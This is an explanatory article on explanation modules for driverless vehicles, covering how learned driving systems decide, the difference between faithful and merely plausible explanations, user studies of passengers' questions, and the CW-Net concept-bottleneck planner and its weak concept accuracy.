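# Explanation Modules for Machine-Learning Driverless Vehicles: What They Can and Cannot Deliver

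## How a learned driving system decides, and what an explanation module adds

An explanation module is the part of a self-driving vehicle that explains the vehicle's driving decisions to people, on request or unprompted. A passenger might learn from it why the car left the motorway a junction early, or an engineer why it braked on an apparently empty street. The module itself does no driving. How accurate its explanations can be depends on how the driving decisions are made. Increasingly, those decisions come from neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour developers shape with example data rather than by writing rules.

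Driverless service has grown beyond small volunteer trials. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that September, about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

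### One decision, from camera to wheels

Suppose a driverless car brakes as it draws level with a traffic cone near the kerb. In a staged system, the older way of building driving software, a chain of separate programs produces that braking, each passing its result to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

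Sensing gathers the raw data. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, radar measures the speed of objects even in bad weather, and satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car itself. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, such as a cone ahead on the right, a van in the next lane, or a person on the pavement. This step is nearly always learned, because nobody can write rules for what a cone looks like in every light.

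The car must also work out where it is on a stored map. *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2022) describes the widely used method, which scatters many guessed positions over the map and favours those that fit the sensor readings. An engineer can see at a glance how uncertain the result is from the spread of the guesses. Neural networks can locate the car faster or more precisely, but they are harder to adjust by hand and often give no measure of uncertainty.

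The prediction step then estimates what everyone else will do in the next few seconds, such as whether the van will pull in or the person will step off the kerb. Developers usually train this step on recordings of traffic.

Choosing a route is a different kind of task. The road network is a graph of junctions and links, each link has a weight such as expected travel time, and a search algorithm finds the path to the station with the lowest total weight. If a passenger expected another route, the software can easily give a true explanation by adding up the weights of both routes and showing where they differ. Driving systems used to choose a lane and a manoeuvre (keep going, give way, move out) by following rules or searching a handful of options, but now they often learn how to choose.

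The planner is the software that decides where the vehicle goes in the next few seconds. It produces a trajectory, which is a path with its timing. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the most common form as a list of coordinates (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each giving the car's intended position at a given moment. The list has no entry for "brake", but the points get closer together as the car slows. At ten points a second, for example, they are one metre apart when the car is travelling at 10 metres a second. The controller then converts the list into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

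In a classical planner the reason for the braking is still there to be found. Zheng and colleagues point out that such planners work from objectives that people wrote: stay far from obstacles, keep up speed, limit sideways acceleration. In simplified form,

cost of a trajectory = a × (nearness to obstacles) + b × (time lost) + c × (sideways acceleration),

where a, b and c are numbers the engineers set, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. To find out why the car slowed, an engineer compares the terms for the braking trajectory with those for one that holds its speed. If the difference lies in the obstacle term, and the obstacle is the cone, that is the answer. It is an answer about the planner only. If perception took a scrap of orange plastic for a cone, the printed reason is correct about the software and wrong about the street.

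### Staged systems, end-to-end models and VLAs

The main advantage of the staged design is that faults are easy to find, but Kapse identifies two drawbacks. Errors in one stage carry into the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. The hand-made interfaces between stages also discard information. An object detector typically passes on only a box and a label, without the surrounding scene that might have helped the planner infer what the object was doing there.

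An end-to-end model avoids those interfaces by using one trained network to turn sensor data into a trajectory. An early example, the road-following system ALVINN from the late 1980s, fed a coarse camera image and a laser range image into a small network that produced a steering direction. Many modern versions also learn to map the road and track other vehicles, and Hu and colleagues class these separately from networks that output only actions. Engineers can inspect the extra outputs, but a correct box around the cone shows only that the network detected it, not whether the trajectory depended on it.

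A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. The chip maker NVIDIA described one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, written instructions. A language model first writes a short account linking what is in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing because a cone narrows the lane (invented wording). A second network, the action expert, then refines random noise step by step into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which convert into 64 future positions covering about six seconds. NVIDIA reports that the whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds in the vehicle.

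NVIDIA counts readable reasons among the advantages of this design, and Hu and colleagues likewise call VLAs more interpretable than networks that only output actions. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the written reasoning is correctly reflected in the trajectory that follows. The design allows this but does not guarantee it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert has access to all the language model's stored internal values, which are computed from the images and the motion history as well as from the sentence. The trajectory can therefore respond to the cone, or to something else in the picture, without relying on the sentence. Experiments are needed to determine how much the sentence matters in a given model.

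Some VLAs instead use what Hu and colleagues call a dual-system design, in which a vision-language model supplies guidance, as text or as internal signals, and a separate planner turns it into motion. The planner can enforce physical limits and safety constraints. It may also depart from the guidance, in which case any text describes guidance the car did not follow.

### How the networks learn

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training adjusts these weights, and there are two main ways to do it.

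Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of human driving. For each recorded situation sᵢ, the network outputs an action π(sᵢ). The training procedure compares this with the driver's action aᵢ and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total error, for example the sum of (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)². The method is simple, and developers don't have to define good driving. Its weakness is that a small error can put the car in a position that no recorded driver was in, where the next error is likely to be larger.

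In reinforcement learning, the system acts, usually in simulation, and its results are scored, with points for progress and a penalty for a collision. It learns to drive in a way that maximises the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number no greater than one, sets how much later rewards count. This takes a great deal of trial and error, someone must design the rewards, and what works in the simulator may fail on the road.

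Developers now often combine the two. NVIDIA first trained Alpamayo-R1 on worked examples and then refined it with rewards. *IRL-VLA* (2025) describes a model that learns first by imitation and then from a reward model. The reward model is itself trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. In such a system even the standard of good driving is learned, so an engineer cannot look it up as a written rule.

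A VLA's text and actions have separate training targets. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, the language part of Alpamayo learns to reproduce a reference explanation word by word, while the action expert learns to reproduce a recorded action. To train the action expert, the procedure mixes the recorded action a with random noise ε, as z = (1 − t)ε + ta, and trains the network to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. Neither target measures whether the text and the action depend on each other, so a model can do well on both when its explanation suits the scene but its braking has some other cause. NVIDIA's later reward stage does push the text and action towards agreement, but they can agree without one depending on the other.

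### Why the weights hold no readable reason

ALVINN was a small network, with about 36,600 weights. Its two images supplied 30 × 32 and 8 × 32 input values, and road brightness supplied one more. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs. Each unit multiplied its inputs by its weights, added the results and passed the sum through a fixed curve. An engineer who wanted to know why ALVINN steered left could print every multiplication, but nobody could use the printout, even though it would be a full and accurate account of the cause.

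Zheng and colleagues borrow a distinction between descriptions that are complete, meaning they accurately capture how the system operates, and descriptions that are interpretable, meaning a person can understand them. A printout of the network's weights is complete but not interpretable, while "It braked for the cone" is interpretable but may be false. This gap is wider in larger networks, and NVIDIA tested versions of its model with up to 7 billion parameters. Smaller networks have the gap too, because in an ordinary network no single weight stands for "cone". The same weights take part in every decision, and what each contributes depends on the others and on the current image.

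Training also doesn't force the network to use human categories internally, because it scores only the output. In recordings, drivers slow down near cones, and cones tend to come with workers, narrowed lanes and queues of braking cars. A network that responds to the cone and a network that responds to the brake lights beyond it could match those recordings about equally well. Hu and colleagues list this problem, called causal confusion, as a persistent weakness of imitation learning. The two networks would behave differently only on a street with a cone and no queue, and an engineer would have no obvious way to tell them apart beforehand by inspecting their weights.

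### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. An explanation module can provide a post-hoc or a built-in explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the decision and plays no part in it. For example, a second network trained to caption driving videos could take the clip of the braking and produce "the car slows because there is a cone by its lane". A built-in explanation draws on quantities that the planner itself uses to decide, such as the cost terms of the classical planner. In a learned planner, developers can add a layer and train its units to represent situations people can name. The sentence from a VLA doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model writes it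 before the trajectory exists and the trajectory may or may not depend on it.

An explanation can convince people without being true of the car. Suppose a passenger sees a traffic cone, hears that the car is slowing for it, and is satisfied. The explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the cone caused the braking. If the cause was a van's brake lights further up the road, the explanation is wrong and nobody in the car can tell. A faithful explanation can also sound implausible. "The car slowed because of a bright reflection on the wet road" might be exactly right, although it describes a malfunction and would strike everyone as one.

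A counterfactual test can help separate the cases. Engineers remove the cone from the recorded scene, run the driving software on it again, and check whether the car still brakes. If it does, the cone was not necessary, but it may still have played a part. The cone and the van might each have been enough alone, in which case removing either one changes nothing. Running the scene without the cone, without the van, and without both settles the question. The cone can also account for some of the lost speed and the van for the rest, so Omeiza and colleagues favour treating faithfulness as a scale.

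A wrong explanation matters more to an engineer than to the passenger. If the car brakes for distant brake lights but the module reports a cone as the cause, a team that believes the report will collect more footage of cones and retrain the network, and the car will keep braking for the lights.

### Where the proposal came from

People had studied explanations in cars before 2021, but two surveys that year set out the general case for fitting vehicles with explanation modules. Omeiza and colleagues proposed an "explainer" that receives data from perception and localisation, planning, vehicle control and the event data recorder, the car's equivalent of a flight recorder. It would give accident investigators a time-stamped log and answer other people's questions one at a time. Their leading example is the Molly problem, posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which an unoccupied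 self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone. There are no witnesses, so the only account of what happened must come from the vehicle.

That design depends on stages that can each output a record of what they did. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021, since revised) instead offered a framework for end-to-end driving, which has no such stages.

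Together, the surveys claimed four main benefits. Passengers and the public would trust the vehicles more. Engineers would find faults faster because they would have a record of each action and its explanation. Investigators and courts could establish who was accountable for a crash. Manufacturers would meet legal duties to explain automated decisions, especially those in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

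Fault-finding and accountability need faithful explanations, but trust can rise with explanations that are merely plausible. Omeiza and colleagues warn that trusting a system more than it deserves leads people to use it where it does not work. The legal claim was largely a forecast, and they knew of no explainability standard for autonomous driving at the time. The GDPR concerns decisions made with people's personal data, and they apply it to cars on the grounds that a vehicle can record where its passengers go. That argument applies more easily to the handling of location data than to braking for a cone.

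Their strongest reservation was about the evidence. Nearly all the public driving datasets lacked any record of the vehicle's internal states, and the explanations in them came from people trying to rationalise what a car had done, so a model trained on those explanations learns what an onlooker would say. Three years later, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, who had worked on the second survey, wrote in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored how explanations affect the safety of end-to-end driving, for better or worse.

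## Deciding whose questions to answer and what counts as an answer

The 2021 surveys described explanations as useful to passengers, engineers, investigators and regulators, but these people need different answers about the same piece of driving. A designer therefore has to decide who will ask, what they will ask, and what would make an answer good enough, before choosing a method for producing it.

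### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Omeiza and colleagues sort askers into end-users (including pedestrians and cyclists), developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems in general, with separate requirements for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Five askers matter most for an explanation module in a driverless vehicle.

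A passenger cannot take the wheel, so an explanation helps them decide whether to wait, call support, ask for another route or get out. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29, and took 22 rides themselves. Most of the interviewees wanted explanations mainly for unusual events, such as hard braking or a long stop, and one also wanted to know how many minutes the wait would last. The explanations they got contained little information. One regular rider had heard only a remark about complex traffic, always in the same words. Another sat for ten or twenty minutes while his car and a second robotaxi blocked each other at a turn. The screen correctly showed a car ahead, but this didn't help him decide what to do. A passenger has seconds to decide when the car brakes hard and minutes when it is stuck. A wrong explanation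 usually does little harm, although false reassurance could keep someone in a car they ought to leave, and a false alarm could send them out into traffic.

A safety driver, the trained person who sits in a test vehicle and takes over when needed, has a second or two to decide whether to intervene. An explanation of the last manoeuvre arrives too late for that decision, and reading it distracts the driver from the road. It is more useful to know where the car is about to go and whether it has detected a cyclist. An error in this information can directly cause a collision.

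Engineers have hours or days to examine an explanation and can rerun the software, but a wrong explanation leads them to work on the wrong fault. Guidance from the University of York lists three purposes of explanations for engineers: correcting errors, improving performance, and discovering what has a significant effect on learning.

A crash investigator may have months to work but depends on what the vehicle recorded. An error can put the blame on the wrong party and leave the real cause uncorrected in the rest of the fleet. A regulator mostly asks questions before anything has happened, about how the fleet behaves in general. A good explanation of a single braking event is weak evidence of general behaviour, and a mistake affects every vehicle the regulator approves.

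### Five kinds of question

Omeiza and colleagues separate "What are you doing?" from three questions about causes: "Why did you do X?", "Why did you not do Y?" and "What would you do if Z?" Passengers also ask whether they can change what the vehicle is doing.

The module can answer "What is the vehicle doing?" from the trajectory and the list of detected objects. The answer makes no claim about causes, and this is the easiest question to answer truthfully.

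A "why" question asks for a cause, but which cause is relevant depends on an alternative that the asker often leaves unstated. A passenger who asks why the car stopped here may mean "Why here rather than at my door?" or "Why did it stop rather than drive on?" A parking ban outside the door answers the first question but not the second. A contrastive question, of the form "why this and not that?", names the alternative. The answer is then shorter because it can omit anything that applies equally to both options, such as the rain. It is also harder to produce because the module needs information about something the vehicle did not do. Omeiza and colleagues found few contrastive explanations in the research on autonomous driving.

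Answering "What would it do if…?" requires a prediction about a scene that has not occurred. The draft standard ranks its requirements for users from a manual at level 1 to a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 and a "what would you do if…?" function at level 4. Winfield and colleagues considered both functions beyond the state of the art in robotics at the time. A language model can now write a fluent reply to either question, so the difficulty is knowing whether the reply is true. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information relevant to causes. But an assessor establishes a level by checking that the required function is present, so a module with one stock sentence could come close to passing.

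A rider who asks "Can I change it?" wants control, which an explanation module can provide only if the driving software accepts the change. Riders in Deng and He's study could not choose among routes or stop to buy water. One wanted the car to explain a sudden stop and then ask whether he would like to go another way. Another was wary of a speed setting because she thought she would be responsible for a crash if she had raised the speed.

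In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), passengers state how they would like the car to drive, and a language model decides at each step whether to give them an explanation. It is instructed to explain only when the current manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason, such as slowing down after the passenger asked to go faster. This spares passengers constant explanations. But the language model receives only the request, a short description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings. It gets nothing from inside the network that chose the manoeuvre, so it has to guess that safety was the reason.

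### What people ask when they can ask anything

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) collected people's questions directly. In their first study, 17 licensed drivers each watched six 30-second clips filmed through a windscreen. Two clips showed uneventful driving, two showed a near-crash and two showed a crash. The researchers told participants that the vehicle was fully autonomous and that they could ask it questions in a chat window. A researcher typed the replies, using experts' notes on each clip, and answered "I don't know" when the notes had nothing relevant.

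The participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers grouped into five categories.

| What the question was for | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | Was anyone hurt, and could the car have avoided it? |
| Learning what the vehicle can do and how it works | 23.3% | Is dense traffic harder for it? |
| Checking a guess about what happened | 18.5% | Was it too close to the car in front? |
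| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | Why did it move forward with a car ahead? |
| Learning its status and surroundings | 15.5% | Where are we, and do the sensors work? |

No category of question dominated. The two that deal most directly with particular manoeuvres, checking a guess and contesting a decision, made up 37% of the questions. A module that only explains manoeuvres would therefore leave many questions unanswered. A map, a sensor self-check or a well-written description of the vehicle would answer many of the others, without an account of the planner's reasons.

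Most questions began with "why", "what" or "how". Participants seldom asked "why not" or "what if" outright, but they did ask contrastive questions in other words. For example, someone who asks why the car moved forward with a vehicle ahead wants to know why it did not wait. After one sudden lane change, a participant asked whether the car could have pulled into the right lane instead of the centre one, and learned that another car was approaching there. Participants asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main one, so a module that gives only one reply will often leave questions unanswered.

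The percentages reflect what people wanted to know after something went wrong more than what they would ask on an ordinary ride. Four of the six clips showed a crash or near-crash, and participants had few or no questions about the uneventful ones. Some questions also arose from the set-up, since viewers of a forward-facing video cannot feel whether the car has been hit.

The second study tested whether answers help. Molaei and colleagues recruited 83 new people, showed them six crash or near-crash clips, and replaced the hidden researcher with GPT-3, which is far weaker than newer language models. One group saw only the clips. A second also read a fixed text about each clip, a third could ask questions, and a fourth had both the text and the questions. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz on what had happened. The median score was 56.7 with clips alone, 58.3 with questions, 65.1 with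 the text, and 65.1 with both. The text made a clear difference to scores, but the chance to ask questions did not, with or without the text.

One likely reason is that people did not know what to ask. In the group with questions only, 42% of the questions were about the events in the clip, compared with 29% in the group with both. Most of the rest were general questions about self-driving vehicles, which GPT-3 answered correctly only 61% of the time in one group and 48% in the other, against about 95% for questions about the clip. On a separate test of knowledge about AI in vehicles, the group with both scored a median of 68 and the others 64, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

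The researchers drew both the text and the quiz's correct answers from the same expert notes, so people who read the text had, in effect, already seen many of the answers. The result still supports giving passengers a short, unprompted account of a serious event, since many will not think to ask for the important facts.

The study provides no evidence on whether a vehicle can answer truthfully. The clips came from a large American study of ordinary motorists, so human drivers made every decision in them. The researchers rewrote the notes in the first person, as if the vehicle were speaking. In one exchange, the supposed vehicle came too close to the car ahead because its attention was on communication, which sounds like a distracted motorist. GPT-3's 95% measures agreement with the notes, and there was no planner whose decisions its answers could truthfully describe.

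### A route question with an exact answer

Some contrastive questions have complete answers. Suppose the route software adds a route's travel time in minutes to a penalty w for each unprotected left turn, meaning a turn across oncoming traffic that no signal is holding back. Route A takes 18 minutes and has three such turns, while Route B takes 21 minutes and has none.

cost of A = 18 + 3w

cost of B = 21

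With w set at 2, A's total is 24 and B's is 21, so the car takes B, the route with the lower total. A passenger who asks "why not A?" can be told that A is three minutes faster but has three left turns across traffic, and that the software counts each turn as two minutes. This answer is complete because the turns add six to A's total and the shorter time subtracts three, which accounts for the full difference of three between the routes.

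The same arithmetic can be used to answer "what would it do if?" questions. The routes tie when w is 1, and A wins only below that. At w = 2, A would also win if it took less than 15 minutes, or if it had one such turn instead of three. If the operator lets passengers choose their own penalty, a passenger who sets w to 0.5 lowers A's total to 19.5 and gets the route they wanted. An engineer can check each of these answers by changing the relevant number and rerunning the search.

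Real route software has the same structure with more terms. ROS's *lanelet2 routing*, the documentation for an open-source mapping library, separates traffic rules, which determine where a vehicle may go, from cost modules, which rank the permitted paths. A true answer to "Why not A?" can therefore be either that A was closed to the car or that it was open but had a higher routing cost.

An explanation module that reports routing costs needs to get their units right. *export/buildRoutingMap* documents a tool that reproduces the routing costs of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It multiplies each lane's length in metres by √(4.167 / speed limit), with the limit in metres per second, and adds 50 for a left turn, 20 for a right turn or 100 for a U-turn. A lane change adds 500. At a limit of 60 km/h the square root is one half, so a left turn counts as much as 100 metres of road and a lane change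 as much as a kilometre. The documentation labels the turn penalties as equivalent to seconds, but the formula adds them to scaled metres. A module that relied on the label would wrongly tell passengers that a left turn counts as 50 seconds.

A company may also have an exact answer and withhold it. According to *[Page update] Routing penalties*, a forum post by an editor of the navigation app Waze, the app measures its penalties in time and does not disclose their values. A car could still tell the passenger that it avoids left turns across traffic, but the passenger could not check whether that preference determined the route. Even full disclosure would explain only why the software chose the route. The 18 minutes is a forecast that traffic could make wrong, and only the company can explain why it set the penalty at two minutes.

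### The same question about a learned lane choice

Suppose the car moves into the left lane, and the passenger asks why it did not stay in the right one. A bus is ahead in the right lane, a cyclist is beyond it, and the car has a left turn in 600 metres. Any of these might be the reason. If the lane came from an end-to-end model, its output was one list of future positions leading into the left lane. The model may never have computed a trajectory for the right lane, so there is no second total to subtract from the first.

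Someone has to specify the alternative before the question can be answered. Staying in the right lane could mean crawling behind the bus, stopping, or edging round it, and the model might score one of these far higher than the others. A fair comparison uses the right-lane trajectory that the model scores highest, and finding it requires a search.

The module should next establish how strongly the model preferred the left lane. Some planners score a set of candidate trajectories, and the module can read those scores. A model that refines random noise into a trajectory, as Alpamayo-R1 does, can be run many times on the same scene from different noise. If 94 of 100 runs go left, the preference is strong, but if only 55 do, the module should tell the passenger that the two lanes were nearly tied. A model that always gives the same single output provides neither kind of evidence. Scores and counts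 also don't explain the preference. For example, scores of 0.81 for the left lane and 0.64 for the right don't show how much travel time and turns each contributed.

To find the reason, engineers need counterfactual tests, as with the traffic cone. They remove the bus, remove the cyclist or alter the route instruction, one change at a time. If the car stays in the right lane only when the bus is gone, they have evidence for a contrastive answer, that the car would have stayed there if not for the bus.

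With ten objects in the scene, removing each one in turn takes ten runs, but testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds per cycle, ten runs take about a second and 1,024 take about 100 seconds. Repeating each combination 100 times to allow for random noise takes nearly three hours. These times exclude the work of editing the images convincingly, and the vehicle's own computer is busy driving. An engineer can wait for such an answer, unlike a passenger in the moving car. In the meantime, the module can report that there is a bus ahead and that the car is moving left, as long as it does not claim that the bus is the reason for the move.

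### Writing the specification

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) sets out general requirements for systems that explain themselves. An explanation should serve a stated group and goal in a given context, and the system should be able to adapt the explanation's timing and scope. The explanation should measurably improve understanding and follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. Leue and colleagues argue that full correctness is achievable because the systems they have in mind correspond to models from the ground up. This argument fits route search well but not a trained network, because nobody has a readable model of the network to prove correct. For a network, the requirement has to become a test that the explanation could fail.

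For each question the module will accept, the design team can write down the question, who will ask it, which sources the answer may draw on, when the answer is due, and what test it must pass. The times in the examples below are starting points for a team to adjust.

| Asker | Question | Permitted sources | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why not route A? | Costs and closures the route software used for both routes | 2 seconds after the question | The stated differences add up to the gap in cost, and removing them reverses the choice |
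| Passenger | Why did we brake hard? | Detected objects and the trajectory; a cause only where a planner quantity or a counterfactual test supports it | 5 seconds after the braking | In re-simulation of recorded cases, removing the named cause prevents or weakens the braking |
| Safety driver | What will it do next? | The current trajectory | Before the manoeuvre starts | The car then does what the display showed |
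| Engineer | Why not the right lane? | Recorded inputs, repeated runs and re-simulation | One day | The named change shifts the choice more than removing unrelated objects does |
| Crash investigator | Why did it not stop? | Records from the time, and the software version that was driving | Set by the investigation | A second team gets the same result from the same records |
| Regulator | What would it do if a child ran out? | Results from many scenes, with the failures included | Before approval | The prediction holds, at the stated rate, in scenes the developer did not choose |

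The list of permitted sources keeps out plausible guesses. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the module may not take the cause from a second network that captions the camera video, however sensible the captions sound. It may use the captions to describe the scene, as long as it presents them as a description.

The deadline for an answer depends on the situation as well as on who asks. The studies reviewed in *When2Talk* (2026) found that delivery time, perceived risk and driving difficulty all affect how people judge a vehicle's explanations. If an answer to a passenger's question about hard braking is late, it can go into the app's trip record, where the deadline is later and engineers have had time to test it.

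Answers for passengers also need a comprehension test, because a true answer fails if they misread it. A team can show passengers the answer and ask what the car would have done without the named cause. An answer that passes this test must still pass the one in the table, since a false reason can also be easy to understand.

The specification also needs to list the questions the module will decline to answer. Winfield and colleagues recommend something similar in an example about a hospital cleaning robot, whose makers write down why they do not need the higher levels of transparency. A vehicle's module might decline any question about why a learned planner chose its lane until re-simulation has produced a result. Until then, the module should tell the passenger what the car is doing and that the reason is not yet known.

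## Building the explanation into the planner

Re-simulation takes too long to explain a learned lane choice to someone in a moving car. A developer can instead change the planner so that every decision passes through quantities people can name, and draw the explanation from those. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built a planner of this kind, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), and ran it in a test vehicle. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

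### Replacing the reward layer

CW-Net modifies an existing learned planner that chooses among ready-made options. For each scene the planner has 146 candidate trajectories. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the scene and a candidate into a list of numbers. The reward layer turns that list into a single number, the reward, and the planner selects the candidate with the highest reward. In simplified notation, with s for the scene, τᵢ for candidate i, E for the encoder and R for the reward layer,

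chosen trajectory = the τᵢ with the largest R(E(s, τᵢ)).

The numbers that E produces have no names, so the reward cannot be explained in words. CW-Net takes out R and puts two new parts in its place. A concept classifier C turns the encoder's numbers into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer R′ receives only those scores:

chosen trajectory = the τᵢ with the largest R′(C(E(s, τᵢ))).

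Researchers call the classifier's output a concept layer. They call a network with this structure a concept bottleneck model because information has to pass through the concepts to reach the decision.

Training keeps the encoder's weights fixed and adjusts only the classifier and the new reward layer. The classifier learns from about 130 million labelled driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The reward layer learns to reproduce the original planner's choices. It therefore inherits that planner's faults, which makes it useful to engineers trying to find them. In the preprint, it picks the same trajectory as the original planner 94–95% of the time.

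### Three trajectories and two concepts

Suppose the car is coming up behind a stopped van, with a cyclist in the lane to the left. The planner has three candidates, and the reward layer simply multiplies each score by a weight:

reward = −2 × (approaching stopped vehicle) − 3 × (close to cyclist).

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
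| Slow down | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Move left | 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.0 |

The car slows down because that option has the highest reward, −1.1. If a passenger asks why it did not hold its speed, the answer is the van, since the whole difference of 1.0 comes from the first concept. If the passenger asks why it did not move left, the answer is the cyclist, which counts against moving left by 1.5 and outweighs the 0.6 in its favour from the van. The car would have moved left if that option's cyclist score had been below 0.3.

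The answers from these invented numbers are as exact as those for the route with three left turns. A real reward layer has more concepts and may combine them in a more complicated way, but an engineer can still change one score at a time and see whether the choice changes. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no edited video.

### Driving scores and concept labels

Adding the concept layer cost almost nothing in driving quality. In the preprint, CW-Net's driving scores are within 1% of the original planner's.

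The concept predictions are much less accurate. Only 23% of the concepts the classifier reports match the labels (precision), though it finds 77% of the labelled concepts (recall). Overall accuracy is 54%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.31. For bicycles, F1 is 0.00, so the classifier correctly identified almost none of the labelled bicycle scenes.

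Precision can be low when a concept is rare, because even a modest false-alarm rate then produces more false alarms than there are real cases. But rarity doesn't explain the 54% accuracy, since a classifier that always answered "no" would score well above that on a rare concept. The preprint's figures do not support MIT News's claim that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

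### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues report three cases in which the explanations changed what a safety driver believed about the car. The cases involved parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist.

The parked-cars case is the weakest evidence for a built-in explanation because the car was running a different version of the system. In that version, the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner, which still chose trajectories with its old reward layer. The displayed concepts did not affect the decision, so the explanation was post hoc.

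In the cone case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. This counterfactual test ruled out the cone without any help from CW-Net. CW-Net's display showed the concept for a stopped vehicle ahead, although no vehicle was there. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) attributes this to the planner's training data. The display gave the researchers another cause to investigate, which would otherwise have been hard to guess. An engineer could test this cause by lowering the stopped-vehicle score and checking whether the planner then produces a plan to drive on.

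In the most serious case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had recognised the danger. The concept display suggested that it had not, and he became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that the car stopped only because a separate rule-based emergency braking system activated. Tomov adds that the vehicle as a whole did detect the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on that detection.

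The driver reached the right conclusion, but the display gave him weaker evidence for it than the story suggests. If the car's classifier recognized bicycles as poorly as the one in the preprint's tests, "close to cyclist" would have been missing from the display whatever the planner was doing. He couldn't have told from its absence whether the planner ignored cyclists or responded to them through some other score. The classifier works from the planner's own encoder, so its failure to find cyclists after so much training is reasonable evidence that the encoder holds little information about them. But that failure occurred across many scenes, and the safety driver saw only one.

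The cyclist case also shows that explaining the planner does not always explain the vehicle's behaviour. Something after the planner stopped the vehicle, so a module that took its reason for the stop from the planner's concepts would have been wrong even if every concept score was perfect. The cause can also lie before the planner. In a fourth case, which Kenny and colleagues dropped, a fault in the generator that supplies the candidates caused the behaviour, rather than the displayed concept. CW-Net can explain why the planner chose one candidate over another, but not why the generator never supplied a better one. An explanation module therefore needs a record of which component produced the final command and which candidates the planner had.

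### The online study

The researchers also ran an online study with 120 people, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with a mistaken belief about why the car behaved as it did. Average agreement was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them. The effect size d (the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers) was 1.58, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

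So the explanations strongly changed what people believed. A safety driver with a better mental model of how the car behaves and why may well take over sooner, as the one in the cyclist case was ready to do. But the study did not measure takeovers, reaction times or crashes avoided. People may also drop a belief because a confident explanation contradicts it, whether or not the explanation is true. To separate this effect from better understanding, an experiment could show one group real concept scores and another group scores from a different scene.

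Most of the authors, including Tomov, worked at Motional, which had an interest in a good result. The accounts also differ on where the car drove. Tomov's article on the company's website mentions public roads around Las Vegas as well as a private test track, while the preprint places the road cases on a closed course or a private lot.

### What the scores carry besides their names

Tomov makes the strong claim that if a car using CW-Net brakes, it is because a particular concept triggered the braking. In the MIT News article, Kenny likewise calls the system causally faithful and says this provides certain guarantees.

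Part of the claim is true by construction. The new reward layer receives only the concept scores, so those scores do cause the planner's choice. However, the design does not guarantee that a score measures what its name describes. The "close to cyclist" score is whatever the classifier computes, and training only makes it match the label approximately.

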